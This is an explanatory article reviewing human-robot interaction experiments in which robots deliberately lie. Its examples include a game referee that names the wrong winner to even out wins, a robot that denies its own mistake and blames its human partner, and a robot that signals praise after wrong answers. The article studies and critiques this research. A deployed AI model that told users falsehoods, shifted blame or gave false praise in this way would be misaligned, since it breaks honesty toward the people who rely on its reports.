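# Verbal lies told by robots in games and tasks, for the user's benefit or the robot's own

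## What counts as a robot's lie, and how its effects are measured

Since 2010, researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI, the study of how people and robots deal with one another) have built some robots to tell people things that are false. In a whack-a-mole game that Vázquez and colleagues ran in 2011, a robot referee sometimes named the wrong winner of a close round to help the player who had lost most catch up. In an experiment by Wijnen, Coenen and Grzyb (2017), a robot made a mistake, denied it and blamed its human partner, which protected the robot to the extent that a machine has interests to protect.

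*Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025), a systematic review of experiments on deceptive robots, covers lies told for the user's benefit and for the robot's own, and supplies much of the vocabulary for comparing them.

### Falsehood, silence, vagueness and error

Verbal deception includes more than outright lies. *RoboLeaks*, a 2025 proposal by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues for robots whose gestures would give away their lies, distinguishes falsification (stating something false) from concealment (leaving out a truth) and equivocation (obscuring the truth with vague wording). If a robot keeping score in a game tells a person who has just won a round "You lost," that is falsification. Moving on without mentioning the result is concealment, and saying "That was a close one" is equivocation. Verbal falsification also includes false announcements that take the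 place of a sentence, such as a display lighting up the wrong player's name.

If a robot says "you lost" because its camera misread the person's hand, the statement is false, but it is an honest error because nobody planned it. The person hears the same words as in a lie and often cannot tell a lie from a software fault. This ambiguity affects how people judge these robots, and it has no close parallel in a game against a human who cheats.

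Deceptive movement is also distinct from verbal lying. A robot cheats without saying anything false if it changes its hand shape in rock-paper-scissors after seeing the other player's, or if its arm heads for one object and then swerves to another.

### Who gains, and what the lie is about

The usual way of sorting robot lies by who benefits comes from *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (2013), by Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology. They found that nobody had yet proposed basic definitions of robot deception. Their taxonomy classifies deception by whom the robot deceives (a human, or something else, such as another robot or an animal), who benefits, and whether the method is physical (the robot's body misleads, as in camouflage) or behavioural. Each of these three dimensions has two values, which gives eight types. A spoken lie to a person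 always has a human target and a behavioural method, so the taxonomy separates such lies only by who benefits.

Self-oriented deception serves the deceiver, and other-oriented deception serves someone else. In *Robot Deception*, an online summary of this research, Shim credits the distinction to the psychologist DePaulo and gives "you look great today!" as an example of the other-oriented kind. Shim counts a lie as other-oriented only if it benefits the person who hears it. The whack-a-mole referee's lie fits that definition only loosely, because the player who really hit first hears the false result and loses a point. A broader definition, under which the lie may benefit the listener or another person, covers this case.

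Esposito and colleagues found two studies in which the lie helped neither the person nor the robot. In one, a robot gave bad hints in a memory game, and in the other, a driving assistant invented a police warning. A finer scheme by the economists Erat and Gneezy, which *RoboLeaks* summarises, classifies lies by their outcome for both sides. A "selfish black lie" helps the liar and hurts the target, and a "spite black lie" hurts both. A "Pareto white lie" helps both, while an "altruistic white lie" helps the target at the liar's expense. The scheme has no category for a lie that neither helps nor hurts either side, which is roughly what an experimenter produces when a lie is meant only to test how people react.

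In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher sorts robot deception into three kinds by what the robot misleads people about. In external state deception, the robot gives a deceptive signal about the world outside itself, as when a diagnostic robot misleads patients about their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment. In superficial state deception, it signals a capacity or internal state that it lacks, for instance by expressing concern for its user. In hidden state deception, it conceals a capacity or internal state that it has, for instance by turning its eyes away while a concealed camera goes on recording. Danaher considers the hidden kind by far the most worrying and argues that the superficial kind is mostly not deception at all. Rosero and colleagues later used these categories to ask people which robot lies they would accept, according to AIhub's *Will humans accept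 robots that can lie?* (2024).

Most of the lies told in games and shared tasks concern external states, such as a score, a winner, or the cause of an error. A robot that denies its own mistake is in a sense also talking about itself, but Esposito and colleagues classify the denial as deception about external states. That seems reasonable, because a past mistake is an event, while Danaher's other two categories concern capacities and inner states. An apology in which a robot claims to feel sorry falls outside the external category because it concerns an inner state. The reviewers merge Danaher's superficial and hidden categories into one, deception about the robot's state, arguing that people infer what is hidden from what they can see.

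### Whether a scripted machine can lie

In most of these experiments, a researcher wrote the false sentence beforehand and the robot spoke it on cue, which raises the question of whether the robot lied. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, lists three criteria that philosophers and linguists often treat as central to lying: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive the listener.

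A robot can meet the first condition. On the second, Kneer argues that a machine can hold information and mark it as true or false, whether or not we call that belief. The referee meets this standard if its program registers who hit first before it announces someone else. A robot that plays a false line at a fixed moment is a less clear case, because it can do so without representing the truth.

Esposito and colleagues do not think robots meet the third criterion. They hold that a robot "cannot technically deceive" but can be an instrument of deception, and that only the humans who develop it are responsible for the consequences. This is hard to dispute for scripted experiments. For Danaher, robotic deception requires a signal that breaks the expectations people normally attach to such signals and serves an ulterior end. That end may belong to a third party or, if the machine is autonomous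 enough, to the robot itself, so Danaher wants people to ask whose motives a deceptive robot's signals serve. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, do not require intention. They argue that if a person ends up with a false belief, there can be deception even if no one meant it.

Alan Wagner, a roboticist at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, defines a lie in *Lies and Deception* (2016) as a false statement by an individual who knows it is not true. A deceptive lie also requires a conflict between speaker and listener, so that the speaker gains and the listener loses. A white lie is therefore a lie but not a deception. Wagner represents each situation as a table of payoffs. With a polite lie both sides do better, with a white lie the listener gains and the liar's payoff does not change, and with a bluff the liar wins what the listener loses.

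Wagner tested the idea with a guessing game on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot looks at a playing card, a person guesses red or black, and the robot announces the colour without having to show the card. In the cooperative version, both sides gain 10 points if the person believes the guess was right, and both lose 10 otherwise. In the competitive version, the robot loses 10 when the person gains 10, and gains 10 when the person loses 10. Wagner also made the robot either egoistic (choosing what scores best for itself) or altruistic (choosing what scores best for the person), and ran 20 rounds of each combination of game and disposition. In the competitive game, the egoistic robot lied every time the person had guessed right, and at no other time. In the other three combinations, the robot lied every time the person had guessed wrong, telling them that they had won.

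The program had no model of lying. It made false statements whenever they scored higher than true ones. A coin flip supplied the human guesses, so the test is not evidence of how people respond to such lies, but it does define "the robot's benefit" as a number that a designer wrote into a table. In the experiments with people, the benefit is usually less explicit, but a self-oriented lie still serves a goal that somebody assigned to the robot, such as winning the round or avoiding blame.

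Wagner would classify the whack-a-mole referee's false calls as lies but not deception, as long as the robot's own payoff does not depend on a player's loss. Esposito and colleagues classify them as deception, with the research team as the deceiver. They and Wagner disagree mostly about the word "deception", since both trace the robot's goals to its designers.

Kneer ran a preregistered experiment to find out what ordinary people would call a lie. Of 399 people recruited online in the United States, 333 passed the checks. Each read a short story about Ken, a hotel receptionist, who thinks that the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed. Ken tells a guest that the manager is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, others that Ken was an advanced robot. The manager was in her office in one version, while in another she had slipped out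 without Ken's knowledge, which made the statement true by accident.

When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, but the difference was not statistically significant. In every version, roughly three-quarters or more thought that Ken intended to deceive the guest. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the robot about as blameworthy as the human.

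These numbers are striking, but Kneer's story tells participants that the robot, Ken, "thinks" something and can make its own decisions. It is not clear that they would say the same of a machine reciting a script in front of them, and Kneer calls for laboratory experiments with physical robots for this sort of reason. If the finding holds up in those experiments, it creates a practical difficulty for the view that only the designers are responsible, because people who blame the robot may blame the humans behind it less than they should.

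### How researchers measure the effects

Trust is a central outcome in this research, but there is little agreement on how to measure it. Some researchers use existing rating scales, such as the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust or the Trust Perception Scale-HRI. Others write their own questions about honesty or reliability, or observe whether a person takes the robot's next suggestion. In the trust game, which comes from economics, a person receives tokens and decides how many to give a partner. Usually the tokens are multiplied before they reach the partner, who then chooses how many to return, so a person who gives many is relying on the partner to treat them well. Unlike rating a robot, giving tokens requires the person to give something up, but the amount probably also reflects generosity and curiosity, especially when the partner is a robot.

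Eight of the 16 studies that Esposito and colleagues reviewed measured trust. The reviewers could identify the instrument used in six of the eight, and each of the six used a different one. A fall in "trust" may therefore mean different things in different studies.

The Godspeed questionnaire is more standard. It asks people to rate a robot on scales between opposite adjectives, which gives scores for how human-like, likeable and intelligent the robot seems. Four of the reviewed studies used it, but only one, the experiment with the denied mistake, involved a spoken lie about an external matter. Separate scores are useful because a person may like a robot less after a lie but think it no less intelligent.

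A trust score means something different depending on whether participants knew about the lie when they gave the score. A lie that nobody notices can affect people only through its content, such as by making them believe that they lost or did well. Once they notice the lie, or the experimenter explains it in a debriefing after the session, they are reacting to having been lied to. Researchers therefore ask participants to rate how suspicious they were, or ask them an open question. In their rock-paper-scissors study, Short and colleagues (2010) asked whether anything about the robot's behaviour had seemed unusual.

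In the same study, Short and colleagues compared how often people used active and passive forms to describe what the robot did. An active description such as "it cheated me" treats the robot as an agent with a will, while a passive one such as "the round was scored wrong" treats it as a thing that malfunctioned. This method avoids asking people outright whether a robot has intentions, which may put the idea into their heads. The evidence is still indirect, because people also use active verbs for machines they don't think have intentions, as when they say that the printer ate the page.

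How to interpret these measures depends on who is compared with whom. In a between-subjects design, each person meets only one version of the robot. The rock-paper-scissors study used this design. Lecture slides by Hart, one of its authors, titled *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, list a control condition of 20 ordinary rounds and a verbal-cheat condition in which the robot departed from honest play in three rounds. Such designs need many participants because chance differences between groups can be mistaken for an effect of the lie. In a within-subjects design, the same person meets both versions, which makes small samples more informative, but the first encounter can affect their response to the second. In the referee game, for example, trust depended on whether players met the honest or the lying mode first.

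### What the 2025 review covers

In early 2024, Esposito and colleagues searched two databases of academic papers, Scopus and Web of Science, for English-language papers that matched "deception" together with "robot" or "robotic". They had 439 records, including one found by hand. They removed 148 duplicates, screened the other 291, assessed 70 reports in detail and kept 16 studies, published between 2010 and 2023. To qualify, a study had to involve deliberately programmed deception and measure its effects on the people deceived. Experiments in which participants read about a robot deceiving somebody else did not count, so Kneer's hotel story would not qualify. They also kept only studies that explicitly called the robot's behaviour deceptive, so they could have missed studies that described it as error or persuasion.

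Six of the 16 studies fall under verbal lies about external matters: the referee, the denied mistake, the bad hints in the memory game, the invented police warning, the false announcements in rock-paper-scissors, and the praise for older adults regardless of their score. The last may not belong in this group. The review lists it among the spoken lies, but its table of studies describes the deception as a "happy-surprise body gesture".

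The reviewers did not pool the results into one average effect (a meta-analysis) because the studies measured outcomes that were too different. They summarise the findings in words and in a grid of up and down arrows. The arrows show the direction of each result but not its size, and some cells are based on a single experiment. The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate, and think its most serious weakness is that outcomes were defined inconsistently and sometimes ambiguously.

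Only 543 of the review's 2,663 participants were in its six studies of verbal lies, so the total makes the evidence on such lies look stronger than it is. A single study, on whether a robot's justifications soften moral blame, had 1,565 participants. An online version of the driving experiment accounts for 341 of the 543. The other 202 include 14 in the experiment with the denied mistake and 24 in the one with the referee.

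## A robot referee that evened out wins among four players

Twenty-four university students met the lying referee while playing ShakeTime!, a reaction game that Marynel Vázquez, Alexander May, Aaron Steinfeld and Wei-Hsuan Chen built at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The team published the study twice in 2011, first as a one-page conference paper, *ShakeTime! A deceptive robot referee*, and two months later at full length as *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment*. Vázquez, Carter and colleagues (2017) discussed it again in *Methods for Studying Group Interactions in HRI*, which reviews four experiments with small groups.

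The robot's only role was to announce who had won each round. The researchers hoped that spreading the wins more evenly would make people play longer and with more interest.

### The game and its referee

The robot's main body was a turntable that hid the electronics. Several plastic fruits that could vibrate stood on top, along with a roughly human-shaped corkscrew that acted as the referee. Four players sat close together next to the robot, each with a controller, and played a game that Esposito and colleagues call whack-a-mole. In every round one fruit was the target, and the players had to press their button when they noticed it vibrating. The first to press was supposed to win.

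Winners ate grapes and losers ate small pieces of carrot. Vázquez and colleagues chose these foods because they wanted people to eat healthily while they played. The lie was therefore meant to give players both a more enjoyable game and a better snack. Carrots were still the worse prize, at least for one player who had eaten enough of them. Although all four were competing, he asked the others to let him press first "in the spirit of the team", a favor similar to the one the robot did in secret.

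The robot, a corkscrew on a turntable, announced its results without speech. It communicated by gesture, and a monitor behind it displayed simple messages. The false results still count as verbal lies, as they do for Esposito and colleagues, but the findings may not carry over to a humanoid robot that looks at someone and says "you lost".

Players had good reason to believe the referee. When two people press a tenth of a second apart, neither can reliably tell who was first, and both are watching the fruit rather than each other's thumbs. Vázquez and colleagues relied on two common assumptions about machines: that they perceive and remember better than people do, which makes them seem suited to judging close results, and that they have no hidden intentions. The robot did have better information than the players in this game, but it also had a hidden intention, and the players had no independent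 record with which to detect it.

### How the balancing rule worked

In honest mode, the robot named whoever pressed first. It also had two balancing modes, A and B, which differed only in how close a round had to be before the robot would interfere. The rule had these steps:

1. The target fruit vibrates, and the robot registers when each player presses.
2. The robot picks out the players who reacted within a short window, which is 0.5 seconds in mode A and 1 second in mode B.
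3. If there are several players in the window, the robot names the one who has lost the most rounds so far.
4. If there is only one, that player was the fastest and wins honestly.

The following example is invented, not taken from the study. After eight rounds, Ana has won five, Ben two, Chloe one and Dev none.

| Player | Reaction time in this round | Rounds lost so far | Honest mode | Mode A | Mode B |
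|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.35 s | 3 | Wins | Loses | Loses |
| Ben | 0.45 s | 6 | Loses | Wins | Loses |
| Chloe | 0.90 s | 7 | Loses | Loses | Wins |
| Dev | 1.60 s | 8 | Loses | Loses | Loses |

Ana was fastest, so she wins in honest mode. In mode A, the window contains Ana and Ben, and Ben has lost more often, so the robot names Ben. The wider window of mode B also lets in Chloe, who has lost more often than either of them. (The published descriptions leave it unclear whether the window opens when the fruit starts to vibrate or when the first player presses. These times give the same winners either way.)

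The two false calls differ in how easily Ana could catch them. Ben pressed a tenth of a second after her, so she would probably accept that he was quicker. Chloe pressed more than half a second after her, long enough for Ana to feel certain that she was first. Mode B can even out more rounds than mode A, but its lies are easier to notice.

Dev has lost every round and gets no help in either mode, because he is always far behind and the rule only helps players who are nearly fast enough. If all four repeated the same reaction times in mode A, Ben would win three rounds in a row, and he and Ana would then have lost six each. After that, the two would share the wins, while Chloe and Dev would keep eating carrots.

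The robot also did not lie in every round of a balancing mode. It announced the true result if the fastest player was alone in the window or had already lost more often than the others in it. The number of false calls therefore depended on how each group played, whereas the cheating robot in rock-paper-scissors cheated in a fixed number of rounds. The referee also meets Kneer's standard for holding the truth while stating something false, because it had to register when people pressed in order to apply the window.

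Every round had one winner in all three modes, so balancing only moved wins from one player to another. The group could gain only if an extra win raised a frequent loser's interest more than losing that win lowered the interest of the player who had earned it. That is a reasonable guess, but the whole case for calling this lie beneficial depends on it.

### What the players noticed

Each student played in both honest and balancing mode, some starting with honest mode and others with balancing mode. The researchers asked about suspicion, trust (in the form of honesty and reliability), motivation, "flow" (absorption in the game) and appeal. Their main statistical test, a mixed analysis of variance, compared each student's ratings across the two modes and also compared the groups that played the modes in different orders.

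According to Esposito and colleagues, players found it hard to tell the honest and balancing modes apart, and many could not say which one was running, so in that sense the deception worked. But Vázquez and colleagues recall that some participants became distracted from the game because they had started discussing how to work out the robot's behaviour.

The results on suspicion are harder to interpret. Esposito and colleagues first report that neither mode nor order significantly affected suspicion in the initial two rounds (probably meaning the first two blocks of play), and that the two did not interact. They then report an interaction between mode and order, in which suspicion rose among players who went from the honest mode to mode A, with no similar trend among those who went the other way. Both statements can be true only if the second comes from a narrower comparison than the first.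 Without the averages, the rise is best treated as suggestive.

If the rise is real, it may be because people are sensitive to subtle signs that a robot has become more deceptive but not to signs that it has become less so, as Esposito and colleagues propose. Another possibility is that players who start with an honest block learn how often quick presses win and may notice when those presses stop winning, while players who start with the balancing mode have nothing to compare it with.

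The reported pattern could also arise without any special sensitivity. Suppose balancing raises suspicion by *b*, and playing a second block raises it by *s*, perhaps because people have had longer to wonder what the experiment is about. Suspicion then changes by *s* + *b* in players who go from honest to balancing, and by *s* − *b* in those who go from balancing to honest. If the two amounts are similar, suspicion rises clearly in the first group and hardly moves in the second, as reported. Telling these explanations apart would require a group that played two honest blocks in a row, to show how much suspicion rises without any lie.

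Players who became suspicious did not necessarily conclude that the robot was lying. In a survey before the debriefing, players who were more suspicious after balanced play tended to agree more strongly that the robot was malfunctioning. Vázquez and colleagues found it interesting that this link held even when the robot altered the outcome noticeably. The correlation does not prove that players preferred a fault to a lie as the explanation, because the same person can suspect both. But it fits the assumption that made the lie possible, which is that machines have no hidden intentions. Someone who assumes this would conclude that a robot that names the wrong winner is broken.

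A player who blames a false call on faulty sensors misses the lie, but has no more reason to accept the robot's next call than a player who has caught it cheating.

### Trust in the honest and the lying referee

Trust fell when players went from the honest mode to a deceptive one, and it rose when they went from a deceptive mode to the honest one. Esposito and colleagues present this as an effect of order. In their summary grid, they give the referee study both an up arrow and a down arrow for trust and note that the effect depends on the timing of the deception.

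Players trusted the referee more when it was honest, whichever order they played in. Their trust rose over the session if the referee lied first and fell if it was honest first. The up arrow therefore marks a rise in trust when the lying stopped, and is not evidence that the lie increased trust. Unlike the results on trust, the results on suspicion do not mirror each other across the two orders.

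People who could hardly tell the modes apart still trusted one more than the other. They may have noticed individual calls that felt wrong without being able to identify the pattern. The trust measure combined honesty with reliability, so it doesn't show which of the two they doubted. A referee that seems broken scores badly on reliability even with people who don't think it is dishonest. Given the link between suspicion and malfunction, that could account for much of the fall in trust.

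The small sample is another reason for caution. The 24 students played in six groups of four, and ratings within a group were not independent. Players saw the same calls and talked about them, so one player who announced that the robot was cheating could shift all four players' ratings. The effective sample size is therefore nearer to six than it would be with 24 independent participants. Vázquez and colleagues do not think that incidents such as the plea for grapes harmed the experiment, but they accept that such behaviour can change the outcome of a game.

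Asking people more than once was still a strength of the design, because a single questionnaire at the end of ShakeTime! would have missed the changes in trust. Claure and Narcomey (2026) criticise research on fairness in human-robot interaction for measuring perceptions only at the end, even though judgements of fairness shift with new information and with earlier judgements. They ran two studies of how these perceptions change over time in groups. In one, people competed against a robot in a multi-player version of Space Invaders.

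### Whether balancing kept people interested

The lie was meant to make people more motivated and keep them playing longer by spreading wins more evenly, but Esposito and colleagues report no significant difference in motivation or appeal between the honest and balancing modes. They list flow as a third measure but give no result for it.

The study also did not directly test the hope that people would play longer. Esposito and colleagues list only ratings and opinions as outcomes, not length of play. They asked people whether they would play again, but people who say yes might not do so. A direct test would let each group stop whenever it liked and count the rounds it played.

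The sample is too small for a non-significant difference to show that balancing had no effect. By a standard calculation, an experiment that compares 24 people with themselves has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is fairly large for a change in how the robot scores close rounds. Because the players were grouped, the test is even weaker. Balancing could have slightly raised or lowered interest without the experiment detecting it.

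An average can also mask opposite reactions. According to the study's qualitative data, players who thought of themselves as slow found the balancing strategy more appealing and motivating, as one would expect from a rule that takes wins from the fastest and gives them to others. If the slower players gained some interest and the faster ones lost about as much, the average would not change. This evidence comes from the slow players' comments, though, and how slow they felt is not the same as how slow they were, so someone like Dev in the illustration would feel slow but get no extra wins.

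Holladay and co-authors, also at Carnegie Mellon, cite the study among the evidence that deception makes interactions with robots more engaging, particularly in games. The designers of ShakeTime! hoped for this effect, but their results give it less support than the citation suggests.

The claim has better support where the robot is an opponent. Esposito and colleagues summarise a study by de Oliveira, Donadoni and colleagues, *Deceptive actions to improve the attribution of rationality to playing robotic agents*, in which 78 people reported significantly more amusement when a mobile robot made misleading movements during play. A feint is part of the contest, and the player who falls for it usually finds out a moment later. The referee's lie worked only if it stayed hidden, so players could not enjoy the lie itself, and it could affect their interest only by changing who won.

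### How players reacted to the truth

At the end, the researchers told the players what the robot had been doing. Vázquez and colleagues report that some players liked the balancing strategy, while others became less interested, mostly because they thought it was unfair. Both reactions make sense, because the strategy gives everyone near the front a turn at winning by denying some people rounds that they won.

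Learning about the lie did not, overall, put people off playing again. Vázquez and colleagues take this as support for the idea that deception may not reduce people's willingness to interact with robots. That is a fair reading of the answers, but the question after the debriefing was in effect about a different game. Once players know that the referee favours whoever has lost most, its calls no longer deceive them about how the game works, and the rule becomes something like a handicap in golf. Players could be happy with a handicap they know about and still object to having one applied in secret.

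The study had no condition in which the robot announced the balancing rule in advance, so it could not show whether keeping the rule secret made a difference. Players might enjoy a win less if they knew the rule had produced it, and then the lie would serve a purpose. If they enjoyed it just as much, a designer could get the same spread of wins without lying.

Players were also more accepting of lying by this robot than of lying by robots in general. Vázquez and colleagues infer that people will give entertainment robots more room to lie, and they doubt that deception would be equally acceptable in other circumstances. The inference is plausible, but the two questions differed in more than the robot's purpose. The first was about a particular robot whose lies had, at worst, lost people some grapes, while the second was about robots in general, so players could have imagined a machine in a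 hospital or a police station. The players had also just spent time with the game robot and come to no harm, and they gave their answers to the team that had built it. Finding out which robot lies people accept, and why, would require comparing several kinds of robot and several kinds of lie.

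## A robot that praised people whatever their score

In *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, Shim and Arkin (2016) tested a lie that didn't disadvantage anyone else, unlike the balancing referee's false calls, which each made another player lose a round. They had 34 older adults do a hand task and a memory task at the same time while a small humanoid robot reacted to their answers, sometimes with delight when an answer was wrong. They chose this setting partly because caregivers in rehabilitation sometimes lie to patients to encourage them to continue. They expected the false feedback to improve both performance and engagement.

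### Sorting pills while remembering letters

The participants, 22 women and 12 men, were between 58 and 95 years old, with an average age of 69. Thirty of them had never interacted with a robot. The hand task, a common exercise for people with Parkinson's disease, was to sort six different pills into weekly organisers by following instructions on an iPad.

At random moments a beep interrupted the sorting, and a recorded voice read out a string of letters, such as L, K, H, C, Q, T, R. The voice then asked for the third letter from the end, here Q. Because the string could stop at any point, people had to remember the last three letters and update them with each new one while handling pills. They faced ten of these questions.

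The robot, a Nao, responded to each answer with a gesture. Half of the participants got true feedback, with a happy, surprised gesture after a correct answer and a sad, disappointed one after a wrong answer. The other half got the same feedback at first, but once a person had given more than two wrong answers, the robot made the happy gesture after wrong answers too. It gave each of these participants about two false signals on average, and never more than three.

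The robot did all of this with gestures, and the only voice in the task was the recording that asked the questions. The gestures stood in for words, as the referee's did, but a happy pose is probably a weaker lie than a sentence such as "Well done, that's right."

Each participant did the double task twice, once with the robot and once with a small monitor that turned green for a correct answer and red for a wrong one. Shim and Arkin varied which came first. In the false-feedback group, the monitor gave false signals by the same rule as the robot.

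The researchers also misled participants about their pay. They promised $15 for finishing the sorting within 10 minutes with at most one wrong answer, $10 for finishing within 15 minutes with at most two, and $5 otherwise, but everyone received $15.

### Less frustration, but no better memory

The false feedback did not help people remember the letters. Those who received it answered 5.33 of the ten questions correctly on average, compared with 6.6 for those who received true feedback. Shim and Arkin report that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.5, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur by chance half the time if the type of feedback made no difference).

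That p-value doesn't seem to fit the averages. The paper gives a spread of 0.97 for the false-feedback group and 1.95 for the other. Whether these are standard deviations or variances, a standard test on two groups of 17 would give a p-value below 0.05, meaning the deceived group did significantly worse. The false-feedback averages also fit a group of 15 better than one of 17, and everyone included in that group received at least one false signal. If Shim and Arkin left out people who made too few mistakes to trigger a lie, that alone would make the deceived group look worse. Given this uncertainty, the safest conclusion is that the experiment gives no sign that false feedback improved performance.

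The lie did seem to change how the work felt. After each round of the double task, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a standard workload questionnaire covering mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. They rated each from 0 (very low) to 21 (very high). The false-feedback group gave lower ratings on all six, and the difference was significant for frustration (p = 0.044), time pressure (p = 0.009) and effort (p = 0.006).

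Shim and Arkin show the average ratings only as bars in a chart, without numbers. Assuming 17 people per group and one rating each, the p-values imply differences of roughly 0.7 standard deviations for frustration and 1 for time pressure and effort. Those are large effects for two false gestures, and effects detected in small experiments tend to be overestimated. Running six tests also makes it more likely that at least one result is significant by chance. A strict correction for this lowers the significance threshold to about 0.008, and only the result for effort meets it.

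Lower effort is not clearly a good result. Shim and Arkin suggest that the deceived people were more motivated and wanted to finish the task quickly, and they conclude that the false feedback increased engagement. But people who think they are doing well may also stop trying as hard, which would fit the deceived group's lower scores. A separate measure of engagement, such as how long people chose to continue, could have distinguished between these explanations.

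The drop in frustration has at least two possible explanations besides comfort from praise. People who got true feedback may have been more frustrated because they saw the robot look disappointed more often, which is annoying. A third group with no feedback would have tested this. Some of the relief may also have been about money. Under the announced rules, a third wrong answer reduced a person's pay to $5, and the robot began lying at the third wrong answer. Its happy gesture at that moment implied that the person could still earn $10.

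Robots can also encourage people without marking wrong answers as right. Innovations Report's *Trash talk hurts, even when it comes from a robot* describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which 40 people played a game with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. They played better when it encouraged them and worse when it made remarks such as "I have to say you are a terrible player." Some were technically sophisticated and fully understood that a machine was talking. Unlike Shim and Arkin's participants, these players performed differently in response to the robot, but they played a different game and heard actual words.

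### The robot compared with the monitor

Participants preferred the robot's feedback to the monitor's. On five-point scales, they rated it more helpful (3.53 against 3.14), more trustworthy (4.42 against 4.02) and much more interactive (3.94 against 1.91). They also answered slightly more questions correctly with the robot, but the difference was not significant. One person mentioned "a sense of wanting to please the robot", but not the monitor.

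These averages combine people who received true feedback with people who received false feedback, so they don't show that a robot's lie is more comforting than a monitor's. They do suggest that people notice a robot's feedback more and like it better. The higher trust rating is a reason for caution, because the robot and the monitor followed the same rules and were equally accurate. People seem to have trusted the robot more because of its body and manner.

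### What the participants thought about robot honesty

Shim and Arkin also asked people to rate statements about robot deception from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.24 for the statement that a robot can hide or misrepresent information if this can help humans, 3.0 for the statement that a robot should always be honest, and 3.38 for the statement that a robot can deceive people in an appropriate situation.

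Shim and Arkin conclude that people could not decide about such broad statements. Some may have been undecided, but the answers varied by about one point around each average, so people may also have disagreed with each other a fair amount.

Acceptance rose slightly when the question named one of five concrete settings. Shim and Arkin take this to mean that people can accept a robot's well-meant lies once the context is clear. But the statements that named a setting were also limited to deception "strictly used only to benefit humans", a firmer guarantee than any in the general statements. People may have responded more to the guarantee than to the setting.

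*To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, a later paper by Cruz, Chen, Arkin and others, reports a 2023 online survey of Americans about a closely related case, in which a robot falsely encourages a 70-year-old who is learning to sort pills. In a text-only version, 86% of the answers opposed the deception, and in a version with a video, 77% did. Opponents' most common reason was that a mistake with pills can cause serious harm or death.

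That objection does not really apply to the 2016 experiment, in which the robot misled people about letters, not pills. But it does limit what the experiment can show about care, because a robot that helps patients with their medication would have reason to lie about the mistakes that matter most.

### RoboLeaks: a robot that looks uneasy when it lies

Shim and Arkin's robot gave the same happy gesture whether the answer was right or wrong, so people could detect the lie only if they knew they had made a mistake. In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito and colleagues propose a robot that gives false praise while showing signs of discomfort. They hope these signs will make the robot seem more human-like and more transparent.

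They took the idea from research on how people lie. The psychologists Ekman and Friesen suggested that a liar's emotions "leak" out through behaviour the liar does not control. The evidence for particular signs is weak. Esposito and colleagues cite work by Levine that found only two especially reliable signs, a higher voice and wider pupils, and even these are tendencies, not proof of a lie. A robot could in principle be much easier to read than a person, because a programmer can make it show unease whenever it says something false, and only then.

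The proposed test uses the board game Mastermind, in which a student has 8 to 12 turns to guess a hidden row of four coloured pegs. After each guess, key pegs show how many colours are in the right place and how many are right but misplaced. The robot is a Furhat, which has an animated face that can show subtle expressions. It places the key pegs accurately but compliments the student's effort or strategy however badly the guess went. The student can therefore always check the dishonest praise against an accurate score on the board, whereas Shim and Arkin's participants could check what the robot said only against their own memory.

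The experiment would compare three versions of the robot:

- An honest robot gives accurate feedback in a neutral manner and no false praise.
- A calm liar gives false praise in a steady voice, with steady eye contact.
- An uneasy liar gives the same praise with widened, fearful eyes and 50% more blinking. Its voice rises by 10 to 15 Hz on some words, it pauses for 300 to 500 milliseconds, and it repeats words or adds fillers such as "uh".

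Students would first meet the robot in a neutral state, so that they could recognise the change. Esposito and colleagues predict that the uneasy liar will seem more human-like and intentional than the other two versions, and that students will be more engaged and perform better with it. They also expect it to seem more transparent than the calm liar, but do not predict how its transparency will compare with the honest robot's. They expect students to trust the honest robot most and the calm liar least.

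The study has no robot that looks uneasy while telling the truth. If students found the uneasy liar more human-like, the reason could be that blinking and stammering look human whether or not the robot is lying. The honest robot also gives no praise, so comparing it with the calm liar can't separate the effect of praise from the effect of lying.

Esposito and colleagues present no data and do not appear to have published results by December 2026. Two of them, Alessandra Rossi and Silvia Rossi, were involved in *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* (2026), a workshop at IEEE RO-MAN in August, but its announcement contains no results. The closest experiment with the same robot is by Salem and Sumi, who had a Furhat teach 22 Japanese middle school students over ten sessions while using four kinds of deception, including lying and pandering. They wanted to know whether students could detect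 the deception, not whether signs of unease would soften its effects.

### Whether a lie that reveals itself can still comfort

If false praise comforts people only because they believe it, a robot will comfort them less when they can tell it is lying. People's belief in the praise is the most natural explanation of Shim and Arkin's results, since their robot made a happy gesture after wrong answers to tell people they were right. In the Mastermind game, students could see from the pegs that they were wrong, so the praise would have to help in some other way.

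The praise might help by showing goodwill. *Trust in deceptive robots*, by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, describes trust as having three bases: reliability, honesty, and confidence that the other party will not cause emotional harm. It also cites research by Levine and Schweitzer in which some well-meant lies between people increased trust. A student who sees through the praise could trust the robot's honesty less but still feel that it is being kind.

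Evidence on hesitation suggests the opposite. Chen and Yao (2026), in *To ‘errr’ is robot*, showed 63 people videos of a humanoid robot answering requests, then tested what they remembered. People were more likely to remember an answer as a refusal if the robot had hesitated. Another 59 people, who heard the same conversations presented as human speech, showed the same bias to the same degree. If hesitation can make a "yes" seem like a "no", it could also make "good strategy" seem like "bad strategy, but I don't want to say so", which might hurt more than saying nothing. Praise does seem vulnerable to this, because Feldman and colleagues found that untrained observers could tell sincere praise from feigned praise partly by the speaker's pauses.

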